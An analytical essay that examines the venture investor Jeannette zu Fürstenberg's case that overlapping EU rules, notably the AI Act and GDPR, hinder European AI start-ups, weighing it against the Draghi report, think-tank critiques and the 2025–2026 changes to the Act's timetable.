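# Jeannette zu Fürstenberg's argument that regulation threatens European AI competitiveness

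## The investor, the Draghi report and the first argument about capital, to the end of 2024

Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a German venture capitalist who heads the European business of the American investment firm General Catalyst, argues that overlapping and unclear EU rules hold back Europe's young AI companies. She sees two other obstacles: the companies lack growth capital (the large late-stage investment a firm needs once it outgrows its seed money), and Europe controls too little compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models).

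Zu Fürstenberg was already objecting to regulation in 2023, when she campaigned against the EU's draft AI law. In 2024 she spoke mostly about capital. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, published that year, covers many of the same issues.

### Career and financial interests

Zu Fürstenberg co-founded La Famiglia in Berlin in 2016. The firm invested in start-ups at their earliest stage and introduced founders to established industrial companies that could become customers. General Catalyst, which had already invested alongside La Famiglia in several companies, announced a merger with the firm in *Our Growing Family* (2023), and the two completed it in 2024. Zu Fürstenberg is now president and a managing director of General Catalyst. Bits & Pretzels' *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, a conference profile, puts the European investments she oversees at $1.8 billion.

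According to General Catalyst's first-person profile *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, she sits on the boards of Mistral, a French developer of large language models, and Helsing, a German company that makes AI software for armed forces. The Federation of German Industries (BDI), in its own *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, calls these "advisory boards" and adds two more, at Parloa and Legora. In the General Catalyst profile, she also mentions "various lobbying efforts" and a contribution to the debate on the AI Act.

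General Catalyst led a €468 million investment round in Mistral in June 2024 and a €450 million round in Helsing a month later, according to BeBeez. In 2025 Sifted, a news site on European start-ups, put the firm's stake in Helsing at about 12%, which would have been worth some €600 million at the company's valuation of about €5 billion at the time. Helsing has since raised money at a valuation of $18 billion in a round that General Catalyst joined, according to the law firm White & Case. Zu Fürstenberg also invested her own money in Helsing in 2021, when European rules kept La Famiglia from backing a military company.

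### The AI Act and the companies it touches

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets stricter rules where the risk is higher. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor who helped to devise the "risk pyramid" behind the Act, explained this principle in the University of Vienna's *Christiane Wendehorst gives interview on the AI Act* (2024). The Act bans a few practices outright. Providers of high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring or critical infrastructure, must assess risks and take measures against them. Chatbots and AI-generated images mostly carry a duty of disclosure, and most other uses carry no new duty. General-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks, have separate rules. Their providers must document the model, summarise the training data and respect EU copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes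 to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also test for and reduce large-scale risks. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. On the original timetable, the bans applied from February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, and most of the rest from August 2026.

The Act covers Mistral and the American developer Anthropic, also in General Catalyst's portfolio, as providers of general-purpose models. Personio, a personnel-software company and one of zu Fürstenberg's early investments, would face the high-risk duties for any AI tool that screens job applicants. Helsing is different because Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption does not cover civilian uses, which zu Fürstenberg has said Helsing's technology could find later. In *The EU's AI Power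 Play*, Csernatoni (2025) calls for regulation of such "dual-use" AI, which could bring more of Helsing's work under the law. For now, General Catalyst would benefit from a lighter AI Act mainly through Mistral, while Helsing depends far more on how governments buy weapons.

### The 2023 letter against the draft

On 30 June 2023 more than 150 executives published an open letter to the EU institutions, *Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde*. Mukherjee (2023), reporting for Reuters, named zu Fürstenberg, the former French digital minister Cédric O and the Airbus chairman René Obermann as organisers. Two weeks earlier the European Parliament had adopted its version of the AI Act, with new duties for "foundation models", called general-purpose models in the final law.

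O told Reuters that Parliament had moved from a risk-based approach to a technology-based one. Most of the argument depends on this distinction. Under the Commission's first draft, a company that sold a hiring tool would bear heavy duties because hiring is sensitive. Under Parliament's version, the developer of the underlying model would bear duties too, however its customers used the model. The signatories expected disproportionate compliance costs, which they did not estimate, and liability risks. They predicted that companies and investors would then leave, and that a "critical productivity gap" would finally open between Europe and the United States.

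The letter's signatories accepted some regulation. Duty of care in development, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release were, in the letter's words, "requirements that must be enforced". They opposed writing detailed compliance rules into the law, and wanted it to state broad principles that an expert body at EU level would apply and adapt. Zu Fürstenberg's own comment at the time was less moderate. In *European companies claim the EU's AI Act could 'jeopardise technological sovereignty'* (2023), she said the draft had "catastrophic implications for European competitiveness". She added that rules which unfairly burden young companies would endanger a new spirit of innovation, just as European talent was leaving American firms to build technology at home.

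The list of signatories overlaps with her investments. All three founders of Mistral signed, as did Helsing's vice-president for AI and co-founders of Personio and the logistics company Forto. Many others had no such tie, including the heads of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom, so the letter did not represent only her portfolio companies. The interests were not purely European either, since Meta's chief AI scientist also signed, according to *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* (Shin, 2023).

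Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led Parliament's work on the law, replied that the signatories had not read the text carefully and were reacting to "a few who have a vested interest". He said the draft asked only for transparency, which understated its demands. Krempl and Hahn's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm* reports that Parliament's version would also have required developers of foundation models to check them for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and to reduce those risks where necessary. The final Act kept separate duties for general-purpose models, so the objection still applied.

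### The Draghi report

Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) at the European Commission's request. The Commission describes the report as a personal vision. The report appeared in September 2024 and covers the whole economy, with AI as one part of it.

The Draghi report starts with productivity. Output per hour in the EU had reached about 95% of the American level by 1995 and has since fallen below 80%. Draghi traces most of the divergence to digital technology. Excluding the tech sector, he finds that EU productivity growth over the past twenty years roughly matched that of the United States. American developers have produced around 70% of foundational AI models since 2017.

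Draghi's account of start-ups is similar to zu Fürstenberg's. Of 147 unicorns (private companies worth more than a billion dollars) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, most to the United States. European households save more than American ones, but little of the money reaches young companies. The EU accounts for about 5% of venture capital raised worldwide, compared with 52% for the United States.

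On regulation the report contains two numbers that campaigners have repeated ever since. Collison, in *Draghi on Europe*, a collection of extracts by the co-founder of the payments company Stripe, reproduces the passage: the EU has "around 100 tech-focused laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks". These are counts, and they say little about what any one company has to do. Spread over 27 member states, 270 regulators come to ten per country, and no start-up deals with all of them. The mechanisms behind the numbers are more informative. As Lawfare sets out, Draghi identifies five:

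- Filing for patents and other intellectual property across separate national systems is slow and costly, which discourages young companies from using the single market.
- Many EU laws are precautionary and prescribe business practices in advance. Draghi's example is the AI Act's extra duties for models above a threshold of computing power.
- Companies that open subsidiaries in several member states meet different requirements in each, partly because national authorities add rules of their own to EU law.
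- Limits on storing and processing data raise costs and make it harder to assemble large data sets for training AI.
- National rules on public procurement differ, which is expensive for cloud providers.

Only one of the five is a complaint about strict AI rules themselves. The others concern fragmentation, data and procurement, and most of them could harm a company even without the AI Act. Draghi concludes that large companies, often foreign, can afford to comply but young ones cannot. The finding that more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized firms name regulation and administration as their greatest challenge is consistent with this, though it is not specific to AI developers.

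Draghi estimates that Europe needs an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year, or 4.4–4.7% of the EU's output in 2023. The Marshall Plan, by comparison, amounted to 1–2% a year. Private investors would have to supply most of the money, so the report calls for a genuine capital markets union, which would join national markets into one and let savings cross borders more easily. It also proposes that member states issue joint debt to pay for shared projects where political conditions allow, as they did after the pandemic. For companies, Draghi proposes fewer reporting duties and a single EU-wide legal form for innovative start-ups.

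For AI, Draghi wants more public computing capacity, large shared data pools and mergers among European cloud providers. Economists at Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, had serious doubts about these proposals. Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier* (2024) puts the proposed spending on AI infrastructure at €100 billion and estimates what catching up would cost. Meta's most advanced computing centre reportedly held 600,000 Nvidia chips at more than $30,000 each, or about $18 billion for the chips alone. The EU's supercomputer network had a budget of €7 billion for seven years. Equipping all nine of its machines on Meta's scale, and replacing the chips every year as they aged, would cost $162 billion annually.

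Bruegel's deeper objection is that a start-up training a large model needs a business with enough customers to earn back the cost, and Europe has no equivalent of Microsoft's office software or Google's search engine into which such a model could be built. Bruegel therefore advised the EU to concentrate on specialised applications that need far less computing power. It agreed with Draghi that private capital was in short supply, and it counted compliance costs and uncertainty over the AI Act among the real obstacles.

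CERRE's *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, called progress on Draghi's recommendations slow more than a year on. Zu Fürstenberg has since joined the Rhine Group, a forum chaired by Draghi and Collison that aims to turn the recommendations into reforms.

### The autumn 2024 interview

A month after the report came out, zu Fürstenberg recorded a podcast with Sifted. *General Catalyst partner and Helsing, Mistral board member Jeannette zu Fürstenberg* (Lewin, 2024), published in November, contains edited highlights, which focus on money. She said Europe "needs more scaled capital" to close a productivity gap with the United States that was still widening. At La Famiglia she had seeded companies such as Helsing and Mistral, but was "always a bit sad to then see them float away" when they needed more money than a small fund could provide.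 She sought to solve this problem by merging with General Catalyst.

That diagnosis comes from experience, and it also describes what General Catalyst sells. The firm had just closed $8 billion in new funds, including $2 billion for further investment in companies it already backed. Bruegel's figures independently support the diagnosis. Investors worldwide put more than $35 billion into AI start-ups in the first half of 2024, and the EU attracted 6% of it, or about $2 billion. The Mistral round that General Catalyst led that June would make up roughly a quarter of the EU's share. But a large American fund differs from Draghi's remedy because it brings capital to Europe without changing how Europe's own savings reach young companies. Neither common borrowing nor a capital markets union appears in the highlights.

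Zu Fürstenberg's second theme was the use of AI by established industry. She said the *Mittelstand*, Germany's small and medium-sized and often family-owned firms, was as eager to adopt AI as larger companies, but firms of all sizes lacked engineers who could work with the models. She thought the promising path for Europe was to adapt models to particular industries through further training. Her view was close to that of Bruegel, which also saw Europe's best chance in applications. Only about 13.5% of European firms were using AI, according to Eurostat.

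Her ambition went well beyond Bruegel's. She wanted three of the world's ten largest technology companies to be European within ten years. A few months earlier, in *Re-emphasizing Our Conviction in Helsing*, General Catalyst had hoped that three of the ten global AI leaders would be European within two decades. Her goal halved the time and widened the competition to the whole technology sector, including Apple and Microsoft. She called it a dream and gave no calculation of how Europe would reach it, saying only that AI could triple Europe's market capitalisation.

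Zu Fürstenberg's sharpest criticism of government concerned defence procurement. To sell to the German state, a company must first win over the military and then work its way up through parliamentary approval, a path she called "really tenacious". Helsing had managed it with the help of its co-founder Gundbert Scherf, a former adviser at the defence ministry, and she doubted that others could easily do the same. Asked what would let more companies succeed, she said she had not figured it out yet. Helsing's example partly weakens her criticism, since General Catalyst also presents the company as the fastest new entrant ever to win a major defence programme, but a slow system that rewards insiders is still a problem for start-ups without them.

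The highlights contain no criticism of the AI Act and do not mention a shortage of computing capacity. The closest they come to a complaint about rules is a remark that energy companies need help with permits. Sifted's summary of the full episode, *General Catalyst's Jeannette zu Fürstenberg on how to scale European moonshot ideas*, lists funding, productivity and the merger as its subjects. An edited selection is weak evidence of what someone thinks, and the 2023 letter shows that she already supported the regulatory argument. Either she did not stress it in the autumn of 2024 or Sifted did not print it. The argument became prominent again in February 2025, when she and General Catalyst launched the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies.

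## The February 2025 report and its case against overlapping rules

General Catalyst and more than 60 European companies launched the EU AI Champions Initiative at the international AI Action Summit, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris in February 2025. General Catalyst's *Launching the 'EU AI Champions Initiative' to Unlock Europe's Full Potential* (2025) describes a long-term partnership between start-ups and established firms to put AI to work in European industry. More than 20 investors pledged €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years, according to HLTH (2025). Over 110 organisations now support the initiative.

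Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the 'EU AI Champions Initiative'* reported that zu Fürstenberg coordinated the groundwork. Valve World Expo's *EU AI Champions Initiative launched* lists simpler regulation as one of four focus areas, but it quotes her only on Europe's strengths, which she gave as "talent, capital and a strong industrial base". A few months earlier she had said Europe needed more capital. Both statements can be true if Europe has plenty of savings but too little of the money reaches growing companies, which was Draghi's view.

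General Catalyst's *An ambitious agenda for European AI* (2025), a report that accompanied the launch, sets out the detailed case against EU rules. Zu Fürstenberg led the research with four others. Her signed foreword does not mention regulation, so the policy chapter is best read as the firm's position rather than her own.

The researchers spoke to leaders of more than 60 organisations, including Mistral, Helsing and Personio, all of which zu Fürstenberg has backed. The others are companies, investors and AI associations, with no regulators, trade unions or consumer groups. The chapter does not show how many interviewees held any particular view, and it contains no estimate of compliance costs. It is reasonable evidence of what companies find difficult, but weak evidence of how much the difficulty costs them.

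### Why unclear and overlapping rules could slow companies down

General Catalyst's case begins with uncertainty about the AI Act, under which a company's duties depend on the risk category of its product. If a start-up cannot tell which category applies, its customers do not know what obligations they would take on and its investors cannot estimate the cost, so both have a reason to wait. Large companies that adopt AI cannot always tell whether the Act treats them as the provider of a system or only as its user.

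This complaint is about unclear rules rather than strict ones. Buyers can estimate the cost of complying with a strict rule if it is clear, but an unclear rule encourages them to delay, even when it turns out to require very little.

Independent research supports this part of the argument. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Several interviewees said that clients had become more reluctant to adopt AI, and some companies avoided high-risk systems even when this meant losing business. Other interviewees had noticed clients turning to large providers because they assumed those providers' products were more likely to comply. The researchers chose participants for their range of views, so the study cannot show how common these responses are.

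The same interviewees were broadly positive about the AI Act. Companies struggled most with its overlap with other EU laws, and Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Act itself is not the main obstacle. On behalf of the German AI Association, Kilian had signed the July 2025 letter asking for a pause in the Act, so it would be hard to attribute this conclusion to indifference towards business.

General Catalyst's second complaint is that the rules overlap, and the interviews give good examples. The software company SAP expected to have to report the same incident separately under the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law. Medical device makers described a contradiction over the CE mark, which a product needs before it can be sold in the EU. Medical device law requires clinical evidence before the mark, while the AI Act seems to require the mark first.

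In a February 2025 interview with TechCrunch, zu Fürstenberg gave the example of three regulators in conflict over banking. The online bank N26 told Hacker and colleagues that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with the risk-management rules German banks already follow. That suggests duplication more than conflict, since a bank can satisfy both sets of rules but does much of the work twice. Hacker and colleagues suggest removing credit scoring and insurance from the Act's high-risk list if the EU updates its financial legislation to cover the same risks.

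The third complaint concerns enforcement. Member states choose their own supervisory authorities and set their own penalties, and General Catalyst argues that start-ups lack the resources to deal with "27 different compliance schemes". This overstates the problem, because the AI Act is a single regulation with the same core duties everywhere, though national authorities can interpret and enforce them differently. Developers of general-purpose models, such as Mistral, mostly answer to one supervisor, the Commission's AI Office.

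The worry is more plausible for high-risk systems. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) warn of parallel investigations and inconsistent remedies, and expect the combined burden of EU digital law to weigh more on small European firms than on multinationals. But in February 2025 the high-risk duties were still 18 months away, so nobody had yet experienced differences in how the 27 member states enforced them. Even that autumn, one company told Hacker and colleagues that some competitors ignored the Act because there were no authorities to enforce it.

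### How real is the conflict over training data?

The report's main example of conflicting laws concerns AI training data. The AI Act requires high-quality data, while the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, restricts the reuse of personal data. Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not later use it for an incompatible one. A hospital that keeps scans to treat patients cannot simply pass them to a software developer, who must therefore use good data without clear permission to obtain it. General Catalyst describes this as a regulatory gap, with "no clear exemption for AI training purposes".

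The legal analysis by Graux and colleagues suggests a narrower problem. The AI Act's data-quality duty applies only to high-risk systems, whose training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it may barely affect a company that predicts turbine failures from sensor readings. Where both laws apply, the AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR in force.

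The GDPR also allows developers to train AI models on personal data if the training serves a "legitimate interest", is necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Two months before General Catalyst published its report, the EDPB (2024), the board of European data protection authorities, set out how to apply this test to AI models. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, write that organisations welcomed the confirmation that legitimate interest can apply but had hoped for more practical solutions. The law firm CMS stresses in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* that legitimate interest is not a default permission and that a developer must justify its use.

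Under purpose limitation, a company with a legitimate interest in training a model on old customer records must still show that the new use is compatible with the reason it collected them. General Catalyst is therefore right that the law contains no simple exemption, but wrong to imply that developers have no lawful option.

The AI Act and the GDPR conflict more sharply over sensitive data. To check whether a hiring tool rejects ethnic minority applicants more often than others, its provider needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR generally forbids it to process. The AI Act permits such processing to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but Graux and colleagues conclude that this permission is not a legal basis under the GDPR. Hacker and colleagues treat the same provision as a usable exception and want to extend it to all AI systems. If specialists disagree about what the provision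 does, a start-up without a legal department has little chance of being sure whether it may use the data.

Graux and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is the combined burden of two poorly aligned frameworks, "not an absence of law". A public authority that buys a recruitment system, for example, must assess its effects on data protection under the GDPR and on fundamental rights under the AI Act. The two laws define high risk differently. If the provider later changes the software, it is unclear under either law whether the authority must repeat its assessments. General Catalyst's broader complaint about overlap is stronger than the example it chose.

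Regulators have begun to respond. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, an undated set of slides, describes joint guidelines that the EDPB and the Commission were drafting. It also describes a proposed amendment that would let developers rely on legitimate interest if people had an unconditional right to opt out.

The report makes a similar complaint about health care, where developers who cannot pool patient data have to move their algorithms from one hospital's data to the next. General Catalyst considers this inefficient. Csernatoni sees a commercial opportunity in federated learning, a closely related technique that trains a model on data held in several places without combining the data. The method protects privacy but takes engineering effort that a small company may not be able to spare.

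### Regulating applications and "real harms"

The policy chapter announces six areas for action but makes only five recommendations, which cover regulation, data sharing, investment, infrastructure and public education. On regulation, General Catalyst wants the EU to harmonise and simplify more than 100 technology laws, publish guidance well in advance and enforce the AI Act uniformly. It also opposes new rules. It does not identify which laws the EU should merge or repeal, so the proposal is hard to evaluate beyond its general direction.

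The report also recommends that oversight concentrate on applications. Model developers would supply "appropriate documentation", and the EU would drop "blanket restrictions at the model level". This continues the 2023 letter's argument. However, the final Act contains no blanket restrictions on models and reserves its heavier duties for the most powerful ones.

Lighter duties for model developers could make compliance harder for their customers. When a small company builds a high-risk product on someone else's general-purpose model, it must show that the product complies. Hacker and colleagues found that such companies often lack the necessary information about the model, and that the Act's main duty to cooperate along the supply chain does not bind the model's developer. General Catalyst has investments in both model developers and companies that build on their models. Its proposal would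 help the latter only if the documentation were detailed enough for them to rely on.

The most far-reaching request is for regulation that addresses "real harms, rather than hypothetical risks". The report does not define either term. Taken literally, the phrase would remove the justification for the Act's duties on developers of the most powerful models, who must look for large-scale dangers before anyone is harmed. These dangers include help with making biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a model. "Hypothetical" could instead mean only far-fetched, but legislators would still have to decide which risks deserve attention in advance of any harm.

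Waiting for evidence makes sense when harms are small, frequent and reversible, because regulators can observe them and adjust the rules. It makes much less sense for rare disasters, where the first conclusive evidence may be the disaster itself. Compensation is of limited use if the damage exceeds the developer's assets, and a developer cannot take back copies of a model it has released for download. Victims may also struggle to prove how an AI system caused their loss. Csernatoni points out that the Commission dropped a planned directive that would have eased this burden of proof.

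According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2025), the safety and security requirements apply to only about ten developers worldwide, and such wealthy corporations can bear the cost. Google can do so more easily than Mistral could.

There are reasonable objections to regulating in advance. Legislators may choose the wrong risks to regulate. The Act's threshold measures computing power, which is an imperfect guide to danger, especially as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. But these objections are stronger arguments for better thresholds and tests than for waiting for harm. Even the 2023 letter accepted safety tests before release.

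General Catalyst also concedes in the report that the trust created by European rules can "serve as a strategic advantage", particularly in finance, health care and energy, where customers worry about risk. The report's fifth recommendation is a public campaign to promote European AI products as safe and compliant with European values. Such a campaign would need rules that customers believed in. The report does not estimate what this trust is worth, so it cannot show whether the gain exceeds the cost of compliance.

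### The productivity forecast

According to the report, generative AI could raise Europe's productivity by up to 3% a year until 2030. The underlying exhibit, from the consultancy McKinsey, gives a much wider range and models the adoption of automation, whereas the report's text refers to generative AI.

| Scenario | 80% of freed working hours go to other work | 100% of freed working hours go to other work |
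|---|---|---|
| Late adoption (2%) | up to 0.2% a year | up to 0.3% a year |
| Faster adoption (27%) | up to 2.5% a year | up to 3.1% a year |

The headline therefore depends on the most favourable combination, in which companies adopt automation quickly and every hour it saves goes into other productive work. The speed of adoption accounts for most of the difference.

The report's text adds that the gain could be worth more than €575 billion a year. The exhibit behind this figure gives it in dollars, as $575.1 billion, or about €560 billion at the exchange rate in HLTH's report on the launch. More seriously, the text combines two different calculations. Growth of 3.1% a year would raise productivity by about 16% over five years, but the $575.1 billion, which is the total potential gain by 2030, is only about 3.4% of the EU's annual output of roughly $17 trillion. The exhibit also covers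 Britain, Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU.

Neither figure measures the cost of regulation. To do that, the forecast would need to compare adoption under the existing rules with adoption under simpler ones. General Catalyst could fairly argue that slow adoption is expensive and that legal uncertainty contributes to it, but the report does not estimate how much legal uncertainty slows adoption compared with a shortage of skills or money.

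### Draghi's diagnosis and Csernatoni's objection

General Catalyst follows Draghi closely on regulation, repeating his count of technology laws and sharing his concern about national differences and limits on data. Draghi also criticised the AI Act's computing threshold, but as one item in a programme that depended on a very large increase in investment. General Catalyst also proposes measures on finance and infrastructure, but it calls a "strong, unified policy signal" the clearest and most immediate catalyst for change. It presents clearer policy as a way to release private money.

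Csernatoni, a researcher at the think tank Carnegie Europe, disputed that order of priorities in May 2025. She argued that underfunding, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure hold back European AI far more than regulation does. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control nearly 70% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider has 2%. In her view the United States and China lead because of investment, computing power and cooperation between government and business rather than looser rules.

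The timing supports Csernatoni's argument, because Europe was already far behind in 2023, before the AI Act became law, so the Act cannot have caused the gap. However, the GDPR had applied since 2018, and the prospect of an AI law may have put off some investors. Csernatoni also suggests that critics often import the idea of European overregulation from the United States, but that does not explain why so many European companies share it. The Stack reported in 2026 that the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens had again criticised overlapping EU rules.

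The best reply to Csernatoni is that regulation contributes to the obstacles she describes. Differences between national rules are one reason European markets remain divided, and investors may hold back when they cannot predict a company's legal obligations. Csernatoni partly agrees, writing that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not", deters founders and investors, and that simpler rules and consistent enforcement can help. Clear guidance would also cost far less than new data centres.

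This reply makes a good case for removing duplication and explaining the rules sooner. It gives much less support to weakening the safeguards, because a company can benefit from knowing its duties even if none are removed. Clearer rules also would not provide the capital and computing power that Csernatoni considers more important.

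## The July 2025 call to pause the AI Act and what the EU did

In an open letter of 3 July 2025, "Stop the Clock", European executives asked the European Commission to propose a two-year pause in the AI Act. The pause would cover the duties for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due within a month of the letter. Zu Fürstenberg signed for the EU AI Champions Initiative, which published the letter. Because the letter is a joint position, we can't tell from it which parts mattered most to her.

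Nearly 50 chief executives signed the call at first, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* listed 50 employers that month, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and BNP Paribas. By July 2026, the copy on the initiative's website had 58 names. Mistral, Personio and Parloa signed, but Helsing, whose military products the Act exempts, did not.

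The signatories wanted a pause because the standards and guidelines that would show companies how to comply were late, and because it would give the EU time to simplify the rules. They did not ask for repeal, and wrote that trustworthy AI must "of course" be subject to regulation. They said they had developed detailed proposals, but the letter contains none, so the pause is its only concrete request.

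A separate letter had appeared on 30 June. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reports that Johannes Schildt, the founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted it after Sweden's prime minister called for a freeze, and that close to 30 start-up founders and investors supported it. Julia Elf, co-founder of Schildt's new company, told Sifted that "the bigger players will probably be fine" because they could afford lawyers, while start-ups might leave Europe. Three days later many bigger players also asked for a pause; a large company may be able to afford compliance but still not know exactly what the Act requires of it.

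The Commission refused a general pause, but the idea already had support in Brussels. Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that member states and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had backed a delay at a ministerial meeting. The letter's signatories welcomed "recent discussions" about postponement. Because this support came before the letter, it is hard to credit the letter with what followed.

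### Could companies comply without the missing guidance?

The AI Act sets out the duties for high-risk systems in general terms. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, must train it on "sufficiently representative" data, but the Act does not specify how to measure this. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such phrases into technical specifications. A company that follows an official standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it has met the corresponding legal duty.

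Without a standard, a company can still comply, but it must interpret the law itself and risk an authority disagreeing. Late standards therefore make compliance more expensive and less certain. The European Parliament and Council, which had set the original deadline, later accepted this argument. In the recitals of their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they wrote that late standards and late national supervisory arrangements had made the burden "heavier than expected".

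Philip Meissner, a management professor, said in ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026) that discussions of AI in many European companies begin with lawyers rather than engineers because companies are unsure what the law allows. This is an expert's impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the interviews by Hacker and colleagues.

The argument was weaker for general-purpose models. Their developers were waiting for a code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet the Act's duties. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, the code was due in May 2025, so the signatories were right to complain in early July that it was missing. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final version a week later,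 on 10 July. On 1 August the Commission recognised the code as an official way to comply (MLex, 2025). The duties began on 2 August.

Three weeks was little time to study the code, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, so developers had another year to correct mistakes. Once the code existed, a lack of guidance could no longer justify a two-year pause for general-purpose models. The signatories also wanted time to change the rules, but to justify that they would have to show that different rules would be better.

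### Who would have gained from a pause for general-purpose models?

In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, published in Fortune that May, Risto Uuk and Sten Tamkivi (2025) had already challenged the case for lighter rules on AI models. Uuk works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, and Tamkivi is a partner at Plural, a European venture capital fund. They argued that the safety and security duties have little to do with European start-ups because only about ten wealthy companies bear them.

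The bureaucracy they wanted the EU to cut was more ordinary. In Estonia, a founder can register a company online in ten minutes for about €200. In Belgium, the notary alone costs more than €1,000 and the process can take weeks, although the same EU rules apply in both countries. Uuk and Tamkivi do not measure how much such differences slow growth, but their example shows that a start-up can face serious delays that have nothing to do with the AI Act.

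Mistral is the hardest case for their argument. If one of its models is powerful enough to fall under the safety duties, the fixed costs of testing and documentation take a larger share of its budget than of Google's. Still, Mistral was among the first companies to sign the code of practice, less than a month after its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the letter asking for a pause. This suggests that Mistral considered the duties manageable, but it does not prove that they are cheap, since the Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden than companies that chose another way to comply.

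A pause would also have freed Mistral's American competitors from the same duties. It could have lowered Mistral's costs without narrowing the gap in money or computing power. Zu Fürstenberg's firm has invested in both Mistral and one of those competitors, Anthropic.

Some of the other signatories run banks, airlines or supermarkets, which are more likely to use general-purpose models than to develop them. A pause in the model developers' duties could even have hurt these companies by delaying documentation they need when they build high-risk products on someone else's model.

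### Draghi's narrower pause

In September 2025 Draghi gave a speech in Brussels to mark the first anniversary of his report. In the full text, *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he called the AI Act a source of uncertainty but said its first rules had "landed without major complications". He credited the code of practice and the Commission's guidelines with clarifying what companies had to do. He wanted to pause only the next stage, for high-risk systems. This was considerably less than the July signatories had asked for, though Nugent (2025), in *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*, presented the speech as support for the industry campaign.

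Draghi also gave a different reason from the July signatories, who wanted to wait for standards. He wanted to wait "until we better understand the drawbacks". This reason is weaker because the EU cannot observe most effects of a duty before companies have to follow it. Voluntary trials could provide some evidence, though companies that volunteer may be better prepared than the rest.

On AI models, Draghi was closer to General Catalyst's February report. He wanted regulators to judge models after release by their actual capabilities and "demonstrated risks", a standard similar to the report's "real harms" and with the same problem for rare disasters.

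He criticized the GDPR most strongly, asking for its "radical simplification" and citing research that found it had raised the cost of data for EU companies by about 20% compared with American ones. This is one of the few estimates of what a European digital rule costs, but the July letter does not mention the GDPR by name.

### How the EU changed the timetable

The Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, as part of the digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The start of the high-risk duties would depend on a later Commission decision, so the proposal was not a simple two-year pause.

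This approach fit the July letter's reasoning better than the fixed pause the letter requested, which could end before the standards were ready. The German AI Association (2026), which signed the letter, welcomed the package but objected to the trigger because companies could not plan for a date they did not know. It also cited the Commission's forecast that the changes would save up to €5 billion by 2029. Spread over the years to 2029, that is roughly 0.01% of the EU's annual output. The forecast does not include investments that companies abandon because the law is unclear, the larger loss that zu Fürstenberg and her allies fear.

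In spring 2026, while Parliament and the member states were negotiating, the heads of seven European technology companies, including Mistral and Siemens, repeated the complaint about overlapping rules in a joint article. The Stack reported that they had met Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and wanted "agile guardrails rather than rigid, detailed requirements". They also asked for merger rules that would let European companies grow faster, and complained about fragmented markets and subsidised competitors.

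Their request is in tension with the July letter, which Mistral, ASML and Airbus had also signed. The complaint in 2025 was that companies lacked detailed guidance, while in 2026 it was that the requirements were too detailed. The two complaints are compatible if the law sets broad duties and voluntary standards supply the detail, much as the signatories of the 2023 letter had proposed. But companies would then depend even more on standards arriving on time.

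The Stack also quoted critics who doubted that lighter regulation would make much difference. David Soldani of Rakuten Mobile thought Europe's real weakness was its computing platforms, and the investor Daniel Keiper-Knorr thought a united capital market would achieve more than any subsidy. Zu Fürstenberg was not one of the seven authors, and she has made no known public statement of her own about the AI Act since the July 2025 letter.

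Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs and migration, defended the Act in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* that April. He said that Europe had "one AI Act for 450 million people", while American companies faced different rules from state to state, and that guardrails gave businesses security. He was right about the text of the law, but when he spoke, the high-risk duties were officially less than four months away and companies did not know whether the EU would postpone them in time. Brunner conceded that Europe could be slow and could learn from American flexibility.

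Parliament and the Council of member states replaced the Commission's trigger with fixed dates. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

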